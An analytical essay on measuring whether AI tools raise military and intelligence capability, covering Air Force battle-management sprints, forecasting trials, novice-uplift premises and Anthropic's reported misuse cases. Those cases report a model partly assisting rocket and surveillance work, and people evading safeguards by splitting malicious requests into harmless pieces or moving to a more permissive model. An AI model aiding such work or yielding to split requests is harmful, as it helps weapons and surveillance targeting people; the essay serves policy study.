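In the Air Force's DASH sprint in April 2025, US and Canadian air battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then faced similar scenarios with prototype software that five teams had written during the sprint. They were not assigned to separate conditions. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account, does not give the number of participants. For each object or unit in the scenario, they had to decide what could and should be done, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Assessors compared the speed and accuracy of the decisions.

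Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, said the average decision took one-seventh as long with the software. He said the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Only the time figure describes people working with the tools. The other figures compare the software's output with that of unassisted people, so they concern M and H. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the tools doubled the number of problems humans could address, which would be uplift, but Cannon's words do not support that. If the software made errors at the same rate as people while producing three times as many valid solutions, it also produced about three times as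 many invalid ones, which someone would have to weed out.

The sevenfold figure includes any benefit of practice, because everyone worked without the tools first and with them second. A crossover trial is meant to cancel this order effect by having half the participants start with the tools. In a hypothetical case where staff took 14 minutes to make a decision without the tools and 2 minutes with them, the measured gain would be sevenfold. If practice alone would have cut the 14 minutes to 10, the tools would account for only a fivefold gain.

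The tools probably saved time, since practice alone is unlikely to make trained battle managers seven times faster. How much time they saved is uncertain, because the second set of scenarios may have been easier or harder than the first. The operators had also spent part of the sprint helping developers refine the software, which gave them extra practice with this type of problem and may have made them want the tools to succeed.

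#### DASH 2: thousands of options

*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes a summer 2025 experiment in which battle management crews had to choose the best available weapon system for a target that had already been identified. Henley does not say how many people took part or how organisers divided them. Seven software teams watched crews work without machine assistance and designed tools based on what they saw. In the final demonstrations, human-only teams competed with human-machine teams on speed, quantity and quality.

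This design could have measured uplift, but the published figures cover only the machines' performance. The machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. According to the official account, the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. The account also reports that 70% of recommendations were valid in one case, and estimates that a single adjustment would have raised that share to over 90%.

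Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that ran the sprint, gave a less enthusiastic account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the algorithm produced 10 options in about 8 seconds, while the operators produced 3 in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, compared with thirty times in the official account, so the two accounts were probably counting different things. He also said that the algorithm's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

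Despite such errors, the crew may still save time, depending on how long it takes to check an option. If 70% of the options are valid and the crew checks them one at a time, it will need about 1.4 checks on average to find a valid one. At 2 minutes per check, the crew has a usable option after about 3 minutes instead of 16. The advantage disappears only when a check takes more than 11 minutes. This assumes that the crew recognises every bad option and that the 70% figure, which comes from a single tool, is typical. A crew that accepted the first option without reading it would finish in 8 seconds but be wrong 30% of the time.

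If the crew has three hundred solutions to one problem, those beyond the first good one add little unless the crew can rank them by risk or cost, or the situation changes and the preferred one is no longer available.

The tools may also have had an advantage that they would lose elsewhere, because their developers had just watched crews work on the same function in the same simulation. Testing the tools on problems the developers had never seen would show how much of the performance depended on that preparation.

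### AI tools against human planners

The Air Force's best-known result comes from DASH 3, held in autumn 2025, but that experiment did not measure uplift. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain drew up courses of action for simulated problems, and AI tools did the same. The problems ranged from standard tasks, such as planning an air strike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, to unusual ones, such as protecting a disabled ship. Evaluators then judged which courses of action were viable and tactically valid.

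According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97% of the best tool's solutions passed, compared with 48% of the humans' options. The AI systems took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said his team observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

Ohlund listed several reservations in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*:

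- The 97% belongs to one tool among six from industry. Its developer had reworked the briefing documents and spreadsheets so that the software could read them easily.
- Most of the people had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience of electronic warfare.
- The organisers put the operators under deliberate stress, with an hour to solve unfamiliar problems. The software was not affected.
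- Security rules kept real performance data out of the experiment, so people had to work with unclassified approximations instead of the figures they knew.
- None of the tools was ready for operational use.

Both sides received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. Software can remember everything, which would matter in a war that presented staff with unfamiliar problems. But the 48% does not measure how experienced planners perform in their own field. The comparison is also lopsided because it uses the best of several tools, while nobody reported the score of the best human crew.

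Weather is another reason for caution. The simulation did not fully include it, so human controllers had to announce effects such as closed airfields. According to Claude's account of DASH 2, the software had overlooked details such as cloud. The clean result in DASH 3 may reflect better tools, or a scenario with fewer chances for this mistake.

The 48% is also a share of options, not of final choices. If a crew draws up three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being valid, the probability that at least one is valid is about 86%. A crew that can tell which of its options is best would then choose a valid plan far more often than 48% of the time. If each crew had also submitted the single plan it would carry out, the evaluation would have better measured the decision that matters.

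DASH 3 supplies figures for H and M but not for T, the team's score, which the Air Force needs most because Ohlund says the tools are not meant to replace planners. The accept-or-reject formula can illustrate how T might behave, using invented acceptance and rejection rates for the crew. Suppose a crew accepts 90% of the best tool's valid plans, rejects 80% of its invalid ones, and replaces the rejected plans with its own, which are valid 48% of the time. The team would then score about 93%. Uplift would be 45 points, but complementarity would be −4 points because the crew would discard more valid plans than invalid ones.

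Operators did use the tools during the sprint. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her experience suggests that people might correct and complete the tools' plans instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Scoring the corrected plans and timing the corrections would have made the experiment a test of uplift.

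*Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a later experiment in the series, which combined several AI tools. Another sprint, in which a Space Force member led a mixed crew, took place in July 2026, according to a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, writes that this sprint continued to demonstrate that human-machine teaming can significantly speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Supporting that claim, like the earlier ones, requires data on how long a comparable crew takes without the tools and how many mistakes each crew makes.

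### Forecasters and other participants

Forecasting is a cleaner test of analysis than agreement with experts, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an analyst raises her estimate of the chance of a ceasefire from 60% to 80% after consulting a model, her score improves from 0.16 to 0.04 if the ceasefire happens, but worsens from 0.36 to 0.64 if it does not. A model that only makes analysts more confident will therefore improve their scores on some questions and make them much worse on others.

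A trial in the second half of 2023 had 991 participants, according to the newsletter writer Sheves. It compared two language-model assistants with a control condition. One assistant imitated superforecasters, people whose predictions have been exceptionally accurate, and the other was deliberately biased. The participants were not necessarily intelligence analysts, and the models are now about three years old, so the trial's design is more useful today than the size of any effect it found.

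The researchers tested whether high- and low-skilled forecasters benefited differently and whether the effect depended on the difficulty of the question. They also looked at the accuracy of the group, because intelligence organisations often combine several analysts' judgements. If every analyst consults the same model, each may become more accurate while their errors become more alike. The average of their forecasts could then improve less than the individual forecasts do, or even get worse, and this would not show up in a trial that scores analysts only individually.

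Other studies have recruited suitable people but have not measured whether AI improves their work. *SmartBook* (2023), which presents a system that drafts situation reports for intelligence analysts, recruited ten military personnel with at least a year of analytical or equivalent experience. Part of the evaluation rated the strategic importance of the questions used as section headings. Such ratings help developers improve a report, but they do not show whether analysts produce better work with the system than without it. *Black Box Warfare* had far more military participants, but measured their willingness to approve strikes. The Brazilian Air Force pilot, *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), has not yet tested its analysts with the assistant, and its researchers want the results read as descriptive.

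The West Point experiment comes closer in one respect, because Kahn and colleagues recorded each cadet's answer before and after the advice. That method could measure uplift if the advice came from a real model, instead of researchers deciding in advance whether it would be right or wrong. It would still not measure the benefit of using the model from the start, for example to choose what to look at first.

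### The experiments side by side

The table covers the five experiments above that compared military personnel with AI tools, or compared their work with and without such tools.

| Study | People | Randomised | Model-alone condition | Accuracy scored | Novices or experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitzl and colleagues | 29, plus 7 experts for the answer key | Yes | No | Yes, against the experts' answers | Novices |
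| Staff college | 14 and 2 | Not described | No, two students ran the agents | Only similarity to the staff's briefing | Officers in staff training |
| DASH 1 | Not stated | No, same staff in both phases | Yes, for output and errors | Yes, but no figures for the assisted staff | Trained battle managers |
| DASH 2 | Not stated | Not described | Yes | Yes, but no figures for the assisted crews | Trained battle managers |
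| DASH 3 | Not stated | Not described | Yes | Yes, for people and tools separately | Trained personnel, partly outside their field |

None of the five experiments gives accuracy for the person, the AI and the two together on the same task. Only Nitzl and colleagues both randomised their participants and published scores for people with and without AI, but their participants were novices and they did not test the AI alone. The Air Force used trained operators and measured what its software could do, but it published no accuracy figure for operators working with the software.

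## From a measured gain to a claim that expertise is spreading

Suppose a well-run trial found that novices are better at identifying where photographs were taken when they have a model than when they have ordinary tools alone. The claim that military expertise is spreading, in the sense that people who lacked a skill can now get the results it gives, depends on several premises, and such a trial would test only the first.

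### Six premises

1. *Novices gain over ordinary tools.* A randomised trial has to show that untrained people do better with search, maps and a model than with search and maps alone. A trial large enough to rule out any gain worth having would refute the premise, but a small trial that found nothing would not. The German soldiers who searched news articles did gain, although their comparison group had only a keyword search.

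2. *They reach a level that matters.* Researchers have to fix the level in advance, and the premise fails if novices improve but stop short of it. The level depends on the purpose. A police force needs an identification that will stand up in court, while a stalker may need only one correct address, so novices can become dangerous while still far below the standard of an analyst.

3. *The gain holds across the whole task.* The trial has to follow each case from the first lead to a finished result. If assisted novices did better at the separate parts but completed no more cases, the premise would be false. The laboratory trial in biology gave a hint of this pattern.

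4. *The gain holds with the data and equipment they could really get.* Participants may use only what such a group could find, buy or build. A gain that disappears when the tester stops supplying a tidy case file would refute the premise. In the account-linking test by Anthropic, for example, the models received posts that someone else would have had to collect.

5. *They can obtain the model.* The trial has to use either a commercial model with its safeguards on or an open-weight model on a computer the group could afford. If the gain appears only with safeguards off, it says little about people who can't get around them. The open-weight models in Anthropic's tests were behind the best Claude models but still capable.

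6. *They can tell good output from bad without an expert.* Participants have to decide for themselves which results to act on, with nobody to correct them. The premise fails if they act on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. Biology novices who used models and felt completely certain were right less than half the time.

All six premises have to hold for the same people using the same model. A trial with safeguards off might support the first premise, and a price list might support the fifth, but together they wouldn't show that novices gain from a model they can get. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%. Some of the premises are probably positively correlated, which would raise that figure, but the case for the conclusion may still be weak even if every premise is fairly convincing.

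The claim that a model lets an agency's trained analysts do more work needs less support than the claim that expertise is spreading, because the agency already has data, equipment and people who can check the output.

### Four stages that must all succeed

In the antiquities case, suppose the police have to link the dealer's accounts, identify her, locate the courtyard and assemble a file that a prosecutor will accept. If any stage fails, the case fails. Suppose also, using invented figures, that experts succeed 90% of the time at each stage and novices 30%, and that success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next.

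| | Success at each stage | Average stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 90% | 66% |
| Novices alone | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 30% | 0.8% |
| Novices, model lifts two stages | 90%, 90%, 30%, 30% | 60% | 7.3% |
| Novices, model lifts all four a little | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 13% |
| Novices, model lifts three stages | 90%, 90%, 90%, 30% | 75% | 22% |

A model that lifts two stages to 90% lets novices complete nine times as many cases as before, but experts still complete nine times as many as the assisted novices. The model closes half the gap between novices and experts in the average success rate per stage, but only a tenth of the gap in completed cases. A different model that gives a smaller lift at all four stages can produce the same 60% average and nearly twice as many completed cases.

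Improving the model at the first two stages, where it already helps, would add little, because novices who never failed at those stages would still complete only 9% of cases. If they could hire someone to do the other two stages as well as an expert, they would complete 66%. Whether novices can hire people with the missing skills may therefore matter more than the next version of the model.

A success rate of 7.3% can still cause harm. If 1,000 novices each try once, about 73 succeed with the model, compared with 8 without it. One novice who attempts ten separate cases has a 53% chance of at least one success, compared with 8% without the model. Failed internet searches take little effort and often go unnoticed, so someone who is content to find any member of a group can try many times, unlike a group building rockets, which loses time and materials with each failure.

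Multiplying the four rates can also underestimate how many novices would complete the case, because some people are good at everything. If 30% of novices could do all four stages without any model and the rest could do none, each stage would show a 30% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives about 0.8%, but 30% of novices would complete the case. Researchers can detect this only by following the same people through the whole task.

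### Averages and thresholds

An average across people can hide as much as an average across stages. Suppose every novice scores 40 points on a test where trained analysts score 80, and a model raises the novices' average to 50. Every novice may have gained 10 points, which leaves them all well below the analysts. Or a fifth may have gained 50 points and the rest nothing, so that one in five now outscores the analysts. The average uplift is 10 points either way, but only the second result suggests that people are acquiring the analysts' level of ability.

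A threshold measure counts how many people reach a level set in advance:

threshold uplift = share who reach the level with the model − share who reach it without

With the level at 80, this gives zero in the first case and 20 percentage points in the second. The measure treats a score of 79 the same as a score of 10, and the result may depend on where the researchers set the level, so it works best alongside the average.

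Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Amazon, set thresholds in advance for the study in which 527 non-experts planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. A gain counted as "material" only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale, or about one point on an 11-point scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with the model and when they used the model to revise one.

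Other criteria applied only to the plans people made with the model. One required experts to rate at least 10% of those plans as equal to expert instruction. Another compared the experts' estimate of a plan's chance of success with how often real plots of that kind had succeeded.

The model met the test for expert-level instruction in all four fields, with shares from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry, but it showed material uplift only in the radiological field. These results are compatible because the experts did not rate the unassisted plans on expert-level instruction, so that rating cannot show what the model added beyond a search engine. A developer who published only the expert-level ratings would have given cause for alarm in all four fields.

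The criteria have weaknesses. Material uplift is a difference between averages with a minimum size, so it doesn't show whether everyone gained a little or a few people gained a lot. Requiring both comparisons to pass makes false alarms rarer, but it would miss a model that helped people write plans and not revise them. The historical standard rests on few cases. The bar for radiological plans was 7% because plotters used an agent in 3 of 42 known plots, while the bar for biology was 26%. Experts gave the biological plans about a 7% chance of success, which was far below the biology bar but would have just met the radiological one. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so all these estimates of success are opinions.

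A targeting trial could rely less on opinion, because testers can check whether an identification or a location is right. It might compare the share of novices who complete at least four out of five cases with no false identifications when they have the model and when they don't.

### What cases of misuse can show

Developers can see some of what people with hostile aims ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its section on cyber operations defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", but the company could observe only the harm caused with AI.

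#### The rocket team in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. Its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, and had separate copies of the model write code, do research and review the results. Safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It also did not identify them as Houthis, the movement that controls most of northern Yemen, according to The Straits Times' *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

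The case is poor evidence that novices acquired a skill. Anthropic writes that the people in its four weapons development cases already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. The Yemeni group may have lacked programmers, in which case Claude did work that they could have hired programmers to do. They had also built an offline simulation toolkit that didn't depend on Claude, so either they could do part of the work without it, or some of its help remained useful after they lost access.

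The failed test doesn't show that the model was useless either. In the four-stage example, a single attempt fails 34% of the time for experts, 93% for novices with the model and 99% for novices without it. One failure makes it less likely that a team is expert, but it barely helps distinguish teams that gained from the model and teams that didn't. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, a study of how violent groups adopt consumer technology, finds that their first attempts to use it tend to fail or underperform, and that the companies behind the technology then keep improving it. If AI-written guidance software follows the same pattern, we should expect an early failure.

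#### Surveillance in Syria and Mali

The surveillance cases are closer to targeting. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, profile Uyghurs in Syria, and approach people who might report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It declined some requests, including one for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

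Here the model supplied a skill that the operator lacked, so this case is better evidence that expertise is spreading than the Yemen case is. But a contractor for a state could have hired an interpreter, or used ordinary translation software with less fluent results. The operator had collected the messages with separate tools, not with the model. Anthropic does not report that the operator recruited anyone.

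In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Because the finished system runs on local computers with local models, Anthropic's ban on the consultant interrupted development but not the surveillance. The system also depends on data from the country's three mobile networks, which few private groups could obtain.

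#### How far the cases reach

The cases prove that people with hostile aims seek this help, come back for more and build it into their daily work, but they can't show what those people would have managed without it. Someone who found the model useless would soon have stopped, perhaps before the developer noticed, so the record over-represents people who found it useful. A ban could in principle serve as a crude experiment by allowing a comparison of a group's progress before and after it loses access. But the developer tends to lose track of the group once it is banned, and in one of the biology cases the operator was back within days.

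The cases also don't show how common such misuse is. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how hard the company looks, and it leaves out everyone who used another developer's model or ran their own. A 30-day sweep of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states is more informative because it also included harmless work. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential.

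In one of its larger claims about output, the company writes that a Chinese unit for religious affairs has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Neither this claim nor the claim that 20 people with Maven did the work of 2,000 includes an error rate.

In the Axios article *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) concludes that very small teams can now do what used to take large numbers of spies, engineers or hackers. The Mali case makes this believable for engineers. The evidence for spies is thinner, because the Syrian case shows that one person attempted work an agency would normally give to several, but not that the attempt succeeded.

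### Money, organisation and cheap labour

Access to a useful model may not be enough to spread expertise. Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the survey on identifying aircraft, proposed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) to explain why some military innovations spread and others don't. He argues that a state or group needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads and the fewer can adopt it. Poorer, more flexible organisations may therefore adopt a cheap but disruptive innovation that rich, rigid ones don't.

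Testing the theory requires measuring flexibility, and researchers disagree about how. The theory expects rigid terrorist organisations to resist suicide bombing, and Horowitz used age to measure how flexible they were. His critics, in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international history and security, object that this doesn't fit the management research behind the theory, and they consider size a better guide. The difference would matter for AI, because a six-person cell that has existed for 20 years looks rigid by age and flexible by size.

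Money is a small obstacle to adopting language models, so the theory suggests that organisation is the larger one. One person can start using a chatbot today, but an army has to clear it for classified networks, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for the chatbot's mistakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, finds that AI plays a growing part in decision support and intelligence analysis in the US military, but expects barriers to slow wider adoption, especially in physical systems such as autonomous drones. If a force as well funded as the US military has trouble adopting AI, a poorer one won't become capable just by downloading a model.

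The opposing view is that AI removes the main barrier to intelligence targeting by making analyst labour cheap. Anthropic holds that the cost of skilled work, more than secrecy, has protected most people from being targeted. A commentary from Pacific Forum, a think tank, also argues that AI lowers the cost of entry for non-state actors, and contrasts it with fighter aircraft and nuclear weapons, which require a lot of money. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show what AI adds to the search engines and maps a group already has.

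The two views conflict less than they seem to, because different tasks have different barriers. Profiling people from public posts takes a computer and many hours of work, so cheaper labour could remove most of the barrier. Building a rocket also takes materials, machinery and a test site. Anthropic itself expects such constraints to keep limiting many groups. Military targeting lies in between, because a location is of little use to a force that can't reach it in time.

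Where they conflict, they predict different adopters. If labour is the main barrier, falling costs should bring in many small groups that had never done this work. If organisation is the main barrier, services that already have data, staff and customers should benefit first. In nearly all the surveillance cases Anthropic describes, state-aligned organisations were pursuing communities that their governments had long pursued. One Chinese state security bureau used the model to write a manual on using AI in its surveillance work, which is the kind of change in training that Horowitz's theory requires. These cases look more like existing services expanding their work than new groups acquiring a skill, although Anthropic may simply find state operations easier to recognise.

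Lone operators are more prominent in the cyber cases, such as a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. This fits both views, because hacking doesn't need heavy equipment or a large organisation.

Cost also affects what "without the model" should mean. A government that lacks analysts can already hire a surveillance company, and one of the banned accounts appears to have belonged to such a company or someone acting for it. For a buyer with money, the model should therefore be compared with a contractor rather than a novice with a search engine. The model may lower the price for that buyer without adding a new ability, but the lower price may give a new ability to a jealous former partner who could never have paid a contractor.

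### Whether to act before anyone has measured uplift

Developers and governments have to decide what to restrict while most of this remains unmeasured. Gupta and colleagues cite the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report*. Policymakers who act early may be relying on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence they may act too late.

Trials are slow, which is one reason to act early. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to obtain 527 usable sets of plans, and needed 67 experts to mark them. By the time a study like that is complete, developers may have replaced the model it tested. Waiting also puts at risk the people a model helps someone find, and they have no say in the decision. Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded, so they have to decide before release.

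Anthropic takes this side. After finding weapons work on its platform, it introduced classifiers to block such requests. It concedes that the classifiers will be imperfect but argues that starting with them and improving them is better than leaving the risk alone. It also tightened its biology safeguards, while acknowledging that tests gave only ambiguous evidence of danger.

The argument against restrictions is that they are certain to hinder useful work but only sometimes hinder hostile work. A rescuer and a stalker may send the same photograph with the same question. In two biology cases, Anthropic found researchers redesigning toxins in ways that could lead to medicines or weapons, and concluded that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends. Hostile users also have more reason than a reporter to work around a block. An Iranian operator's openly malicious requests were refused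 nine times out of ten, but the safeguards worked less well when the operator broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. On another platform, blocked requests from researchers seeking help with a risky virus project were sent on to a competitor's more permissive model.

Blocking can still reduce how much help hostile users get. Anthropic says its classifiers restricted one bird flu researcher's work to its weakest models, and it judged that the resulting uplift was limited. A trial with the strongest model would have overstated the help this researcher could get.

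A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let C be the cost of a restriction to legitimate users, H the harm that hostile users would do if the model really gives them uplift, p the chance that it does, and e the share of that harm that the restriction prevents. The restriction is worth having if:

p × e × H > C

If p is 20% and the restriction would prevent half the harm, H has to be more than 10 times C. If e is only 10% because most hostile users can switch to another model, H has to be more than 50 times C. Trials would reduce the uncertainty about p and give some idea of H, but they would provide no information about e. Two people who agree on every trial result can therefore still disagree about a restriction if only one of them expects hostile users to switch.

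Measurement can also narrow restrictions. Material uplift appeared only in the radiological field, and the developer responded by training the model against the specific problems and updating its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on retesting. If the developer had relied on the expert-level ratings, it would have had grounds to restrict all four fields. It could wait for the results because it had not yet released the model. The same sequence is possible for targeting if developers start recruiting operators well before a launch and competitors don't release something similar in the meantime.

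One option between a ban and open access is to vet users. Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for users whose identity and institution it has checked. Such checks would work less well for targeting, because a freelance reporter may have no institution to vouch for them. An abusive security service would also have impeccable credentials, and in Mali the customer was the state.

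Governments can also reduce the personal information available to analysts by limiting its sale. If much of that information is already online or for sale, as Anthropic says, a limit would hinder analysts with or without a model. Legislators could consider one without waiting for a trial, because its value doesn't depend on how much the model adds.
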